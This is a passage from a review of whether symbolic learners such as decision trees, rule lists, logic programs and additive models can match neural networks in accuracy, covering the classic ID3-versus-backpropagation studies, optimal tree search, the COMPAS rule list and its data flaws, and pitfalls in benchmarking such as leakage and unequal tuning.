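| Pronunciation of "a" | 63.1 | 57.2 | 66.4 |

Over the five data sets, the geometric mean accuracy was 78.5% for ID3, 73.8% for the perceptron and 82.2% for backpropagation. The geometric mean training times were 98, 130 and 15,100 seconds, respectively. Backpropagation was 3.7 points more accurate than ID3 but took about 150 times as long to train.

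Most of this gain came from two data sets. Backpropagation beat ID3 significantly only on heart disease, by 9.4 points, and on soybeans, by 5.1. Only the heart data had numeric features (six out of fourteen), and Shavlik and colleagues suggest that networks do better on such features. A possible reason is the description language. ID3 compares one number at a time with a threshold, so it can only approximate a condition on a weighted sum of age and blood pressure in steps, while a network can compute the sum directly. But replacing the sharp thresholds with soft ones made no significant difference on the heart data.

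Other early results on numeric features conflict. Atlas and colleagues (1990) compared backpropagation with CART trees, and backpropagation did significantly better only once, on numeric data. Weiss and Kapouleas (1989) used four data sets with numeric features, and CART won on two. In the same study, a learner that produces short rules beat backpropagation on three of the four, by at most a few points.

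The soybean data have no numeric features, so such features cannot explain the soybean result. The hidden layer cannot explain it either, because the perceptron has none and also beat ID3 significantly. The perceptron and the network both add up evidence from many features at once. Shavlik and colleagues leave the cause open, but they note that ID3 had only about 11 training examples for each of 17 diseases and more input features than in any other data set.

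Adding up evidence may also help when some of the data are wrong. One wrong value near the root of a tree can send a case down the wrong branch, while in a sum it changes only one term. When the researchers corrupted the data at random, backpropagation did slightly better than ID3 overall, although ID3 did better on the hearing-disorder data.

### What people had already built into the features

The perceptron did better than expected because several of the problems were easy with the given features. On soybeans and hearing disorders, single weighted units could separate the categories perfectly in all ten training sets. Shavlik and colleagues think this is most likely because people had carefully designed the features to reflect the important differences. For chess endgames, people had worked hard to find features a program could learn from. A small gap on such data shows that a tree can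 do well after experts have found the right vocabulary, but not how it would do with raw descriptions of the board.

The encoding of the features also affected accuracy. If colour can be red, brown or white, ID3 normally has to split a node three ways. The researchers replaced each such feature with one bit per value, so that the tree could test "red or not red". This slightly improved ID3's accuracy. It also allowed more general tests and removed the algorithm's undesirable bias towards features with many values. The researchers suspected that other studies had overstated the network's advantage by not using this binary encoding for their tree learners.

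The clearest sign of a mismatch between language and concept came from recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. Towell, Shavlik and Noordewier (1990) had 106 examples and no numeric features. Their network reached a test accuracy of 92%, against 82% for ID3. Shavlik and colleagues considered whether the small number of examples explained the gap, but found it more convincing that the concept is partly m-of-n. Hydrogen bonds can form between the DNA and a protein at several sites, and a promoter works if enough of these bonds form.

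The size of the tree and the shortage of examples could compound each other here. If the concept were "at least five of ten", the tree would have 462 leaves, too many for 106 examples to reach, while a network unit would need only eleven numbers. Fisher and McKusick (1989) had already found on artificial data that backpropagation beats ID3 on m-of-n concepts. But Shavlik and colleagues did not give ID3 a counting test to see whether its accuracy on promoters would rise, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

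*Combining Symbolic and Neural Learning* (Shavlik, 1994) describes a method that turns a trained network into roughly one m-of-n rule per unit. Such a rule is satisfied when at least m of its n conditions hold. The rules were comprehensible and kept the network's accuracy. Rewriting them as ordinary and-rules usually makes the list much longer. The method worked well only on networks that researchers had first built from experts' approximate rules, because it needs weights that fall into a few groups. For these networks, at least, symbolic form did not reduce accuracy, provided the language could express m-of-n conditions.

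Shavlik also reports that the comparisons made since 1989 gave inconsistent results, but that networks were at least about as accurate as trees. Like trees, large enough networks and lists of and-rules can express every concept over yes/no features. The three languages differ in which functions they can express briefly and which ones the learner tends to find.

### How the answers are encoded

The language used for a learner's outputs can reverse the result of a comparison. In the full NETtalk pronunciation task, the learner takes a window of seven letters and outputs the sound and stress of the middle one. Shavlik and colleagues trained on 808 common words and tested on 1,000 others. With one output for each of 115 combinations of sound and stress, ID3 got 64.8% of the letters right and backpropagation 63.0%.

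They then described each answer with 26 bits for properties such as the position of the tongue, the height of the vowel and the type of stress. The learners predicted the bits, and the program chose the sound whose code was closest. Backpropagation's accuracy rose to 72%, while ID3, which now needed 26 separate trees, stayed at about 65%. With the same letters and words, ID3 went from leading by about two points to trailing by about seven.

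ID3's usual version, which stops growing a branch when further tests add nothing statistically significant, scored 49% with the 26-bit code. Having each tree output a probability instead of a yes or no raised this to 56%. Growing the trees fully but keeping yes/no outputs gave 62%, and combining full growth with probabilities gave 65%. Changing the settings of this one symbolic method therefore moved its score by 16 points, more than twice the remaining gap to the network.

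*A Comparison of ID3 and Backpropagation for English Text-to-Speech Mapping* (Dietterich, Hild and Bakiri, 1995) tests three explanations for why backpropagation beat ID3 by several points with this code. ID3 might be overfitting the training words. The network might benefit from sharing its hidden units among the 26 outputs, while ID3 learns each output separately. Or the network's continuous numbers might capture statistical information that the trees miss.

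The evidence supported only the last explanation. ID3 nearly matched the network when Dietterich and colleagues added a simple statistical procedure to it. More complex procedures substantially improved both learners. According to Shavlik and colleagues, an earlier remedy from Dietterich and colleagues also removed much of the difference. It changed only how the program turned the trees' 26 outputs into a sound.

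This is stronger evidence than the promoter result, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the gap between the two learning methods shrank. It does not show that an accurate, transparent model exists for pronunciation. Twenty-six trees grown from more than 4,000 examples, combined with a statistical procedure, may be as hard to follow as the network, and nobody measured whether people could read either one.

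### When a small tree is guaranteed to exist

All these experiments depend on particular algorithms. Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask instead which concepts a small tree could match if someone found the best one. They fix a concept and a set of simple yes/no tests, and measure a tree's size by its depth, the largest number of tests it applies to any case. Its error is the share of cases on which it disagrees with the concept, which depends on how often each kind of case occurs. They prove that exactly one of three things is true of any concept and any sufficiently simple set of tests:

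- For some distribution of cases, trees built from these tests cannot get arbitrarily close to the concept, however deep they are.
- Trees can get as close as desired for every distribution, but no formula based on the desired accuracy alone can limit how deep they must be.
- There is a fixed depth that is enough for every distribution and every desired accuracy.

Separating the points inside a disk from those outside it shows how the choice of tests affects a decision tree's accuracy and size. If the tests can only ask how far left or right a point is, no tree can separate points inside the disk from points directly above it. If the tests can use any straight line, a tree can surround the disk with a polygon and make the error as small as desired. The polygon needs more sides as the points crowd closer to the disk's edge, and there is no limit to how many. But if no points fall in a thin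 ring just outside the disk, a polygon whose edges lie within that ring separates the points perfectly, and the number of sides it needs depends only on the ring's width.

Surprisingly, nothing lies between the last two cases, such as concepts whose trees must deepen at some slow or fast rate as the allowed error shrinks. Bressan and colleagues prove this by starting from a very weak requirement, that for every distribution some tree of a fixed depth d beats a coin flip by a fixed margin. If the requirement holds, a vote among some number r of such trees can be made as accurate as desired, where r doesn't depend on the accuracy. Attaching a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first, a copy of the third to each new leaf, and so on, turns the vote into one tree of depth at most r × d. If the requirement fails, then for any proposed limit on depth they can construct a distribution that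 requires a deeper tree.

For concepts in the fixed-depth case, higher accuracy does not require ever deeper trees, so a gain in accuracy does not always mean a loss of simplicity. But the fixed depth may still be too large for a reader to follow. Any concept over ten yes/no features has a perfect tree of depth ten, so "at least five of ten" belongs to this case, yet its smallest perfect tree has 462 leaves. If the language allows "at least five of these ten" as a single test, the depth falls to one, so the choice of language matters as much as it did without the theorem.

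The theorem guarantees a fixed depth, but the tree itself may have to change with the distribution or the desired accuracy. It also doesn't cover how many examples or how much computing time it would take to find the tree. "Sufficiently simple" means that the tests have a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of cases that they can label in every possible way. For richer sets of tests, the theorem guarantees only a depth that grows at most with the logarithm of 1/error, so halving the error adds at most a constant number of tests. It is not known whether a fixed depth would be enough for these sets too. The same three cases appear for other measures of size, including the size of a logic circuit.

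A tree can also be useful without covering the whole concept. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) lets some leaves pass their cases to a black box instead of making a prediction. The paper compares an exact search for the best tree, an ordinary CART tree whose weak leaves were switched to the black box afterwards, and a version of CART that takes the black box into account while growing the tree. Across 15 real data sets, the average errors of the three methods were within 0.6 percentage points of one another. On some small data sets the errors differed by up to 10.9 points, but no method was consistently best.

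Schwartz and colleagues also tried this on a standard collection of bird photographs, where a network first translates each image into named concepts. A tree that applied at most eight tests to these concepts replaced a second network of about 60,000 parameters and matched its accuracy. The tree handled 57% of the cases, and a black box that worked directly from the images handled the other 43%. A reader could see which cases went to the black box but not how it reached its answers.

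## Fitting the best symbolic model available

A well-chosen description language helps little if the learner searches it badly. Part of the performance gap between a tree from ID3 or CART and a carefully tuned network may come from the tree algorithm's weak search. To rule this out, a researcher has to fit the best transparent model that computing time allows. The table lists the main options.

| Method | What it can express | Cost of fitting |
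|---|---|---|
| Greedy tree | Any concept over yes/no features, if the tree may be large enough | About as long as sorting the data |
| Optimal sparse tree | The same, within a size limit | Seconds to hours; usually limited to depth 4 or 5 |
| Rule list | Ordered if-then rules | Seconds to minutes with a few hundred candidate conditions |
| Logic program | Relations between objects, including recursive ones | Rises steeply with the length of the program |
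| Additive model | A sum of one curve per feature, sometimes with a few pairs | Many small steps, so fairly slow |
| Rules extracted from a network | Whatever the rule language allows | Training the network, then a search for rules |

### Greedy trees

ID3, its successor C4.5 and CART all build a tree from the top down and never revisit a choice. At each node the algorithm tries every available test and keeps the one that leaves the labels on each side as uniform as possible. ID3 and C4.5 measure uniformity by entropy. If a share p of the examples at a node are positive, the entropy is

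H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when all the labels agree and 1 when they are evenly split. The gain of a test is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy after it:

gain = H(p) − (n₁/n) H(p₁) − (n₂/n) H(p₂),

where n₁ and n₂ of the n examples go to the two sides and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of positives there. CART usually replaces H(p) with the Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), which behaves much the same.

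The forager threw away two of the six mushrooms in the table, so the entropy at the root is H(2/6) = 0.918. Three mushrooms have red caps, and the forager threw away two of them, so their entropy is also 0.918. The forager kept the other three, so their entropy is 0. Testing for a red cap leaves an average entropy of ½ × 0.918 = 0.459, a gain of 0.459. Testing for a ring gains 0.252, and testing for growth on wood gains nothing. The algorithm tests for a red cap first, then tests the red-capped mushrooms for a ring, which produces the right tree.

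Counting errors works badly for choosing tests one at a time, though it may seem more natural than using entropy. With no tests, the best guess is "keep" for every mushroom, which makes two errors. Splitting on the ring still leaves two errors, because the four ringless mushrooms are evenly divided. But the split lowers entropy, because it separates out two mushrooms that are certain to be kept.

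Entropy also fails when features matter only in combination. Suppose the forager throws away mushrooms with a red cap or a ring but not both, and the learner sees all eight possible mushrooms. The forager throws away half of the red-capped mushrooms and half of the others, so splitting on the red cap leaves the entropy at 1. Splitting on the ring also gains nothing, and neither does splitting on growth on wood, which is irrelevant. A tree with four leaves classifies every mushroom correctly, but a greedy learner that requires some gain stops at a single leaf and is right half the time. One that splits anyway has to choose at random, and if only two of 20 features matter, it picks a useful one first only one time in ten. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that for any depth limit, there are problems on which a greedy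 tree stays close to 50% accuracy while a tree of the permitted depth comes close to 100%.

### Optimal sparse trees

An optimal-tree algorithm compares whole trees instead of single tests. A common objective is

score = (share of training examples misclassified) + λ × (number of leaves),

and the algorithm looks for the tree with the lowest score, usually within a depth limit. The penalty λ is the amount by which an extra leaf has to reduce the error to be worth having. With λ = 0.01, a tree with 8 leaves and 12% error scores 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20, while a tree with 4 leaves and 14% error scores 0.14 + 0.04 = 0.18, so the smaller tree wins. With any λ below 0.005, the larger one would win.

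A badly chosen penalty can severely weaken the symbolic model in a comparison. Some researchers have set the penalty per leaf to λ = 1/n to get trees with at most n leaves. But van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) point out in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* that a perfect tree with n leaves then scores 0 + n × 1/n = 1, where lower is better. On a yes/no problem, a single leaf that predicts the more common answer is right at least half the time, so it scores at most 0.5 + 1/n. For any n above 2, the algorithm therefore chooses the single leaf over a perfect tree with n leaves.

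There are far too many possible trees to check one by one, so the fastest exact methods rely on two shortcuts. The first is to store results. Testing for a red cap and then a ring leads to the same group of mushrooms as testing in the opposite order, so the algorithm solves that group only once. The second is branch and bound, which discards a split once the algorithm has shown that it cannot lead to the best tree. Suppose that making each side of split A a leaf gives a total score of 0.12. If the algorithm has already shown that the two sides of split B cannot score below 0.07 and 0.06, every tree that starts with B scores at least 0.13, and the algorithm can discard them all.

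These shortcuts let the algorithm prove that no better tree exists, but the worst case can still take a lot of computation. With k yes/no features and depth d, the search can involve on the order of (2k)ᵈ subproblems, which is 320 billion for 100 features and depth 5. Van der Linden and colleagues timed STreeD, a recent exact program, on artificial data. At depth 4, it took minutes for a million examples with 50 features and more than two hours for 100,000 examples with 300 features.

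Optimal trees take more computing than CART, and earlier studies disagreed about whether they are more accurate. Van der Linden and colleagues trace most of the disagreement to whether CART had to respect the same depth limit. On 109 data sets, optimal trees were more accurate on new cases by 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 percentage points at depths 3, 4 and 5. CART without a depth limit did marginally better than optimal trees of depth 5, but its trees were five times as large. On one large data set about electricity, the two methods were about equally accurate with 10,000 training examples, although the optimal tree had eight leaves and CART's had over a hundred. Someone who cares only about accuracy therefore loses little by using CART. But when a comparison limits the size of the transparent model, using a greedy tree such as CART's overstates the accuracy gap by one or two points. Earlier work cited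 by Babbar and colleagues found differences of up to ten points on some data sets.

The same experiments showed that an optimal tree should minimise errors directly. Entropy and Gini impurity gave better greedy trees than error counts did, but worse trees when the program searched for the best whole tree. Entropy helps greedy learners because they cannot look ahead, but it is unnecessary in an exact search.

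Several recent methods save time by giving up or postponing the proof of optimality. Babbar and colleagues noticed that nearly optimal trees tend to make greedy choices near the leaves, and that greedy choices make a tree worse when they are near the root. Their algorithm SPLIT therefore searches all combinations of tests down to a chosen depth, finishes each tree greedily, and then replaces the greedy subtrees with optimal ones. A faster version, LicketySPLIT, looks only one test ahead at each node, and its running time grows with the square of the number of features instead of a high power. Looking one test ahead is enough to learn "red cap or ring, but not both", because once either feature is at the root, the other has a gain of 1. It would not be enough if three features mattered only in combination. On records of bicycle rentals in Washington, DC, an exact program took about 1,000 seconds,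 SPLIT about ten and LicketySPLIT about one, with similar results on new cases.

Numeric features are harder, since every distinct value is a possible threshold. Exact programs can skip many of these thresholds. If the best tree for one threshold makes 30 more errors than the best tree so far, moving the threshold past 30 examples or fewer cannot produce a better one. Even so, the best exact method is typically practical only to depth 3 or 4, according to *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen, 2026). It also fully optimizes the left side of the tree before starting on the right, so a run that hits its time limit can return a lopsided tree that is worse than a greedy one. Kiossou and colleagues instead start from the greedy tree and gradually allow more departures from it, so their method has a usable tree at any moment and eventually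 finds the optimal one. A researcher who reports an "optimal" tree should therefore say whether the program finished.

Shrinking the data also saves time. If a tree may use only ten yes/no features and there are two classes, the table has at most 2¹⁰ × 2 = 2,048 distinct records for those features, however many people it contains. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (Tu and Fan, 2026) merges identical records and gives each merged record a weight, which made STreeD up to 121 times faster without changing the best tree for those features. A second method in the paper also revises the set of features as it runs. Each tree it certifies is the best for the current set, but a tree that uses features outside that set may be better.

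### Rule lists and the COMPAS data

A rule list is a chain of if-then rules in which the first matching rule gives the answer. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) presents CORELS, an algorithm that finds the best list under the same kind of objective, with a penalty per rule. It builds lists one rule at a time from a set of candidate conditions. Later rules cannot correct errors made by earlier ones, so CORELS can reject many lists without completing them. Suppose the penalty is 0.005 and the best complete list so far scores 0.35. If the first two rules of another list already misclassify 35% of the examples, every list that begins with them scores at least 0.36 (0.35 plus two penalties), and the algorithm can discard them all. It also keeps only the most accurate ordering of any set of opening rules. On data sets with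 thousands of examples, CORELS generally found the best list in seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes.

The best-known application is to COMPAS, a proprietary score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica, a news organisation, obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with later arrests. Angelino and colleagues split these data into ten parts and trained CORELS ten times, each time leaving out one part for testing. Seven of the ten runs gave essentially this list:

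1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no new arrest.

The rule lists were right on 66.5% of test cases on average and COMPAS on 66.0%, a difference much smaller than the variation between the ten parts. COMPAS uses a questionnaire with over 130 questions, but the extra information did not make its predictions more accurate here. CORELS had some advantage because it learned from other defendants in the same file, which did not yet exist when COMPAS was developed. Comparing the rule lists with other learners trained on the same features is more relevant to transparency. Random forests, support vector machines and boosted models did not differ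 significantly from the rule lists in accuracy either.

ProPublica had found that COMPAS wrongly predicts new arrests for Black defendants more often than for white ones. The list does too, and its rules also suggest a possible reason. They use only age, sex and prior offences, and the Black defendants in the file were younger and had longer records, with 4.4 prior offences on average against 2.6. Angelino and colleagues say that people can argue about the list's fairness more easily because they can read it, but they do not claim that it is fair.

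The data set itself has serious flaws. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica required two years of records for defendants who were not re-arrested but not for those who were. The two-year file therefore includes 998 re-arrested people who should have been excluded. Removing them lowers the two-year re-arrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and hardly affects the accuracy of COMPAS. But predicting "no new arrest" for everyone would be right 54.9% of the time in the original file and 63.8% in the corrected one, so the advantage of a model that is right about 66% of the time over this guess shrinks from about 11 percentage points to about two.

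The label is also doubtful, because an arrest is not the same as a crime. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that social biases affect who gets arrested and that a model trained on arrests learns them. Using only arrests for violence would make the label more meaningful but leave fewer examples. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) agrees with earlier critics that there is no reliable record of who actually reoffended that could be used to correct the bias. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) adds that, according to the makers of COMPAS, the file lacks several risk factors their score uses. It also passes on advice not to demonstrate new fairness methods on the file. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) questions whether such models do more than flag young defendants, and tests them against simply being under 25.

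The COMPAS result is therefore good evidence against buying an opaque score for this purpose, but much weaker evidence about the general trade-off between transparency and accuracy. The recorded features predict rearrest poorly, and on such noisy data any two learners can differ only slightly in accuracy.

### Inductive logic programming

Trees and rule lists represent each case as a row of features. Inductive logic programming learns rules about relations between objects, such as the definitions of "grandparent" and "ancestor" that Muggleton and colleagues gave to students. Andrew Cropper and Rolf Morel introduced one such system, Popper, in 2021. It finds rules by proposing short programs, testing them and learning from each failure.

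Suppose Ann is a parent of Bob and Bob is a parent of Cal. The user supplies the relation "parent", one positive example of "grandparent" (Ann and Cal) and one negative example (Ann and Bob). Popper might first generate a program with one rule, that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of Y. This program wrongly accepts Ann and Bob, so it is too general, and any program that only adds rules to it will accept them too. It also misses Ann and Cal, so it is too specific, and it will still miss them if conditions are added to its rule. Popper turns both facts into constraints, so one failed program rules out many others. A later program passes both tests with the rule that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. Because Popper tries shorter programs first, the first program that passes is also among the shortest that do.

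The original system accepts only programs that get every example right, so a single mislabelled pair can make the correct definition fail its test, and the constraints then remove it for good. Later versions tolerate errors and minimise the length of the program plus the number of examples it gets wrong. A program with three conditions and two errors scores 5 and beats one with eleven conditions and no errors, which scores 11. The constraints also have to change, so that they rule out only programs that cannot improve on the best score so far.

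This expressive power makes the search very large, so the user has to restrict it by choosing which relations the rules may use and how long the rules may be. These choices give the learner knowledge. A network tested on the same problem should also receive the relations in some form, or the comparison will partly measure what the user supplied.

In a related experiment, Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael (2026), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits while an evolutionary search built a list of rules about the digits the network identified. Later rules override earlier ones, so the search can add exceptions. In 150 runs on 30 hidden rule lists, median final accuracy was close to 100%. An ordinary network trained to answer directly from the images did about as well with much less computing. Because the hidden concepts were themselves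 rule lists, an accurate symbolic model was certain to exist, and the only disadvantage of transparency was the extra computing needed to find it.

### Additive models

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. For a yes/no label, it usually computes

log(p / (1 − p)) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where p is the predicted chance of a positive. Unlike the weights of a linear model, the curves can bend, so risk can rise steeply with age up to 25 and then level off.

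The Explainable Boosting Machine, a widely used program of this kind, starts with a flat curve for each feature and adjusts it through many small corrections. The program fits a small tree to the remaining errors using only the first feature, then adds a fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve. If the tree's output is 0.4 for people under 25 and the fraction is one tenth, the curve rises by 0.04 there. The program does the same for each of the other features in turn, then starts again with the first. Because each correction is small, the program doesn't assign the first feature all of an effect that it shares with others. At the end, the program adds up the trees for each feature to produce a curve that a person can look at.

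A pure sum cannot express "red cap or ring but not both", for the same reason that a single weighted unit cannot. The program can therefore add surfaces for a limited number of feature pairs, which readers can view as heat maps. In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023) also point out that training is slow, every feature ends up in the model, and the many small steps often produce curves that rise and fall repeatedly. A lender might then have to explain why predicted risk rises slightly with income in one narrow range.

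Whether an additive model is symbolic depends on the definition. It can be transparent, since anyone can read a score off each chart and add the scores up. But each curve is a long table of fitted numbers with no short expression behind it, and in that respect the model is more like a network than a rule. A comparison should include additive models if it measures the accuracy lost by requiring transparency, but report them separately if it measures the loss from requiring symbolic form.

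The line between additive and opaque models is also blurred. Schneider and colleagues start with XGBoost, normally an opaque sum of many trees, and limit which features it can use, which can interact, and which must have an effect that only rises or only falls. They search for accurate models with few features, few interactions and few effects that change direction. The resulting models were competitive with or better than ordinary XGBoost and the Explainable Boosting Machine in both accuracy and interpretability.

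### Rules taken from an opaque model

A researcher can train a network and then look for rules that reproduce its answers, instead of learning rules directly from the examples. The rules' fidelity is the share of cases on which they agree with the network, and their accuracy is the share on which they agree with the true labels. Neither measure determines the other. If a network is right on 90% of cases and the rules agree with it on 90%, the rules' accuracy can be anywhere from 80% to 100%. It is 80% if they disagree with the network only where it is right, and 100% if they disagree only where it is wrong.

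Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) use an evolutionary search for this in *NeuroRule*. The search keeps a population of 100 rule sets, recombines and alters them for 200 generations, and favours those that match the network's predictions and contain few conditions. They compared the result with rule sets evolved in the same way from the true labels. For each of three medical data sets, they trained on familiar cases, which had middling values, and also tested on cases with extreme values. The table shows the results when the middle 90% of the data counted as familiar.

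| | Breast cancer | Heart disease | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar cases: network | 97.9% | 88.0% | 72.6% |
| Familiar cases: rules from labels | 95.7% | 86.9% | 70.8% |
| Familiar cases: rules from network | 96.1% | 86.8% | 71.6% |
| Extreme cases: network | 88.7% | 74.4% | 69.7% |
| Extreme cases: rules from labels | 93.2% | 84.6% | 70.9% |
| Extreme cases: rules from network | 93.7% | 83.1% | 70.7% |
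| Conditions in rules from labels | 3.5 | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Conditions in rules from network | 1.9 | 6.5 | 13.9 |

The rules came within two points of the network on familiar cases and beat it on extreme ones. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that short rules capture general principles, while the network fits details. But the network was not a strong baseline. They trained it for a fixed 100 passes with standard settings, and on another split of the breast-cancer data it scored 100% on familiar cases and 76% on extreme ones. They also chose which rule set to report from each run by its accuracy on familiar cases, which may slightly inflate the rules' scores on those cases.

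It is less clear that the network was necessary. When the search optimised only for accuracy, rules learned from the network beat rules learned from the labels in 15 of 18 comparisons. Those rule sets typically had dozens of conditions, and often over a hundred. When the search also favoured short rule sets, rules learned from the network did better in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. Imitating a network and penalising length both seem to keep the rules from fitting noise in the labels, but penalising length takes less computation.

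Kodavanti and colleagues do not report fidelity separately, and the accuracies only loosely constrain it. On the familiar diabetes cases, a network that is right 72.6% of the time and rules that are right 71.6% of the time could agree on as few as 44% of cases or as many as 99%. The rules may be a good model of diabetes, but without a fidelity figure we cannot treat them as an account of how the network decides. Fidelity also depends on the cases used to measure it. When the original data were unavailable, the researchers had the network label randomly generated patients and learned rules from those. These rules were less accurate on real patients. When the search pursued accuracy alone, accuracy on the familiar heart-disease cases fell from 87.6% to 83.3%. Many random patients combine values that never occur together, and the network's labels for them are little more than guesses.

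A language model can also write a tree or a set of rules for a table, either from the column names and descriptions alone or with some examples. The result is as readable as any other tree or rule set of its size, and a researcher can measure its accuracy on test cases. Fidelity here means agreement between the written rules and the model's answers when asked about each case directly, and those answers may well follow a different rule from the one it wrote. The test cases also need more care than usual, because a model may be recalling published rules from its training text. The COMPAS rule list, for example, has been public since 2017.

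## Running and scoring the comparison fairly

A comparison can go wrong even with good features and a well-fitted model on each side. Poor choices about how to split the data, how long to tune each learner or which problems to use can create an accuracy gap between equally good learners or hide a real one. The best-known evidence comes from medicine, where the usual readable method is logistic regression, a linear model that predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.

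Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning*, collected 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning from 71 clinical studies and judged whether the design of each comparison was likely to have biased its result. In the 137 comparisons at high risk of bias, machine learning had the higher AUC, by an average of 0.34 on the scale log(AUC/(1 − AUC)). If logistic regression scored 0.75, a difference of that size would give machine learning about 0.81. In the 145 comparisons at low risk, the average difference was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.18. In the same example, that interval corresponds to a machine learning score between 0.71 and 0.78.

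A later review, *Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication*, judged risk of bias by whether the validation was sound and whether machine learning and logistic regression differed in their predictors, automatic variable selection, handling of continuous variables or treatment of rare outcomes. Three of its 12 studies had a high risk of bias, and all three had given the two methods different predictors.

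The zero difference is weaker evidence for transparent models than it looks. Christodoulou and colleagues found that the most common machine-learning method was the classification tree, used in 30 of the 71 studies, so their review did not simply compare readable models with opaque ones. The studies had a median of 1,250 patients and eight cases of the outcome per predictor. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that a random forest may need over 20 times as many cases per predictor as logistic regression to give stable results. It adds that more than half of the studies did not clearly report how they had tuned their models. Small samples and poor tuning may therefore have hidden a real advantage for machine learning.

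### Splitting the data first

The studies in the clinical review differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show which flaw mattered most. Other researchers have added one flaw at a time to a sound experiment. Most of this work concerns leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the learner before the test. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) cites an ongoing survey that had listed 648 affected papers in 30 fields by mid-2024.

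Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, copied a random fifth of the test cases, with their labels, into the training set. Across eight data sets, this raised the AUC of random forests by 2.55 points and that of logistic regression by 0.65, so two equally good models would appear 1.9 points apart. Logistic regression gained more from another mistake. When Sharma added meaningless features and then selected the best features using all the labels, including those of the test cases, logistic regression gained about 2.5 points and random forests gained 0.74.

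Symbolic learners can benefit from leakage too. Roth repeated such experiments on up to 2,047 data sets and found that unrestricted decision trees gained the most from duplicates among six learners. These trees can keep splitting until a copied case has its own leaf. With 30% duplicates, they gained 0.064 more AUC than logistic regression. Rescaling the features with averages from the whole data set, which textbooks often warn about, changed the AUC by less than 0.005.

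The safe procedure is to split the data first and make every later choice using only the training part. These choices include the features, the thresholds, the candidate conditions for a rule learner, and any correction for rare outcomes. SMOTE, a popular correction method, creates new cases of the rare class by interpolating between neighbours. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), an audit of a much-used data set on departing phone customers, explains that applying SMOTE before the split can put a near-copy of a test case in the training set.

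Some data should not be split at random. If several rows describe one patient, they should all go in either the training set or the test set. If the model will predict the future, the test cases should be later than the training cases. On 14 data sets with real timestamps, Roth found that random splits inflated the AUC by 0.023 on average.

### Equal tuning, in a stated unit

Tuning means trying different settings, such as the depth of a tree or the learning rate of a network, and keeping the best. The amount of tuning each side gets can change the result completely. In *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality*, Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025) retrained a plain neural network on 36 data sets from TabZilla, an influential benchmark. The original researchers had tried at most 30 settings and chosen among them using a single validation set, a part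 of the training data held back for this purpose. The network's average rank was 10.79.

With 100 settings, the same kind of network reached an average rank of 6.09. This improved to 2.1 when Tschalzev and colleagues also used five-fold cross-validation, which trains five times, each time holding back a different fifth of the training data. XGBoost, the boosted-tree method, improved from 5.56 to 1.77. The boosted trees were still ahead, but by much less. The benchmark's explanation of when networks do well also no longer held. On these data sets, the difference between networks and trees had a correlation of −0.85 with the share of the rarest class, but with better tuning the correlation was 0.18.

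Some of the improvement may come from averaging, because the cross-validated runs combined the predictions of all five models. In *TabArena*, a benchmark that is still being updated, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) found that without averaging over settings, their three best methods would all have ranked below the fourth. Averaging trees sacrifices transparency, since a reader would have to follow every tree, but additive models can be averaged because the average of a feature's curves is just another curve. Opaque models should still be averaged, as they would be in practice, but reporting their scores both with and without averaging shows how much of the gap it explains.

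The unit of the budget also matters. Suppose a tree takes a second to train and a network takes a minute. Allowing each 100 trials gives the network 60 times as much computing time, while allowing each an hour gives the tree 3,600 trials and the network 60. Erickson and colleagues list earlier benchmarks with budgets of 1 to 1,000 settings and time limits of 3 to 200 hours. When one side uses a paid language model, the cost in money is also informative. A single budget may not be enough, since rankings can flip as a learner samples more candidate programs.

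Choosing settings by their test scores inflates the reported performance. In Roth's experiments, picking the best of ten configurations this way gave an AUC 0.040 higher than picking one at random. Part of that gain is real, because some configurations are better than others. The gain from picking the best random seed, the number that starts a learner's random choices, is more clearly due to chance. Reporting the best of 100 seeds raised the AUC of random forests by 0.026 but did not change that of logistic regression, which returns the same model every time. An exact tree search that runs to completion would not benefit either, so reporting the best seed favours learners that make random choices.

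### Counting human effort and pretraining

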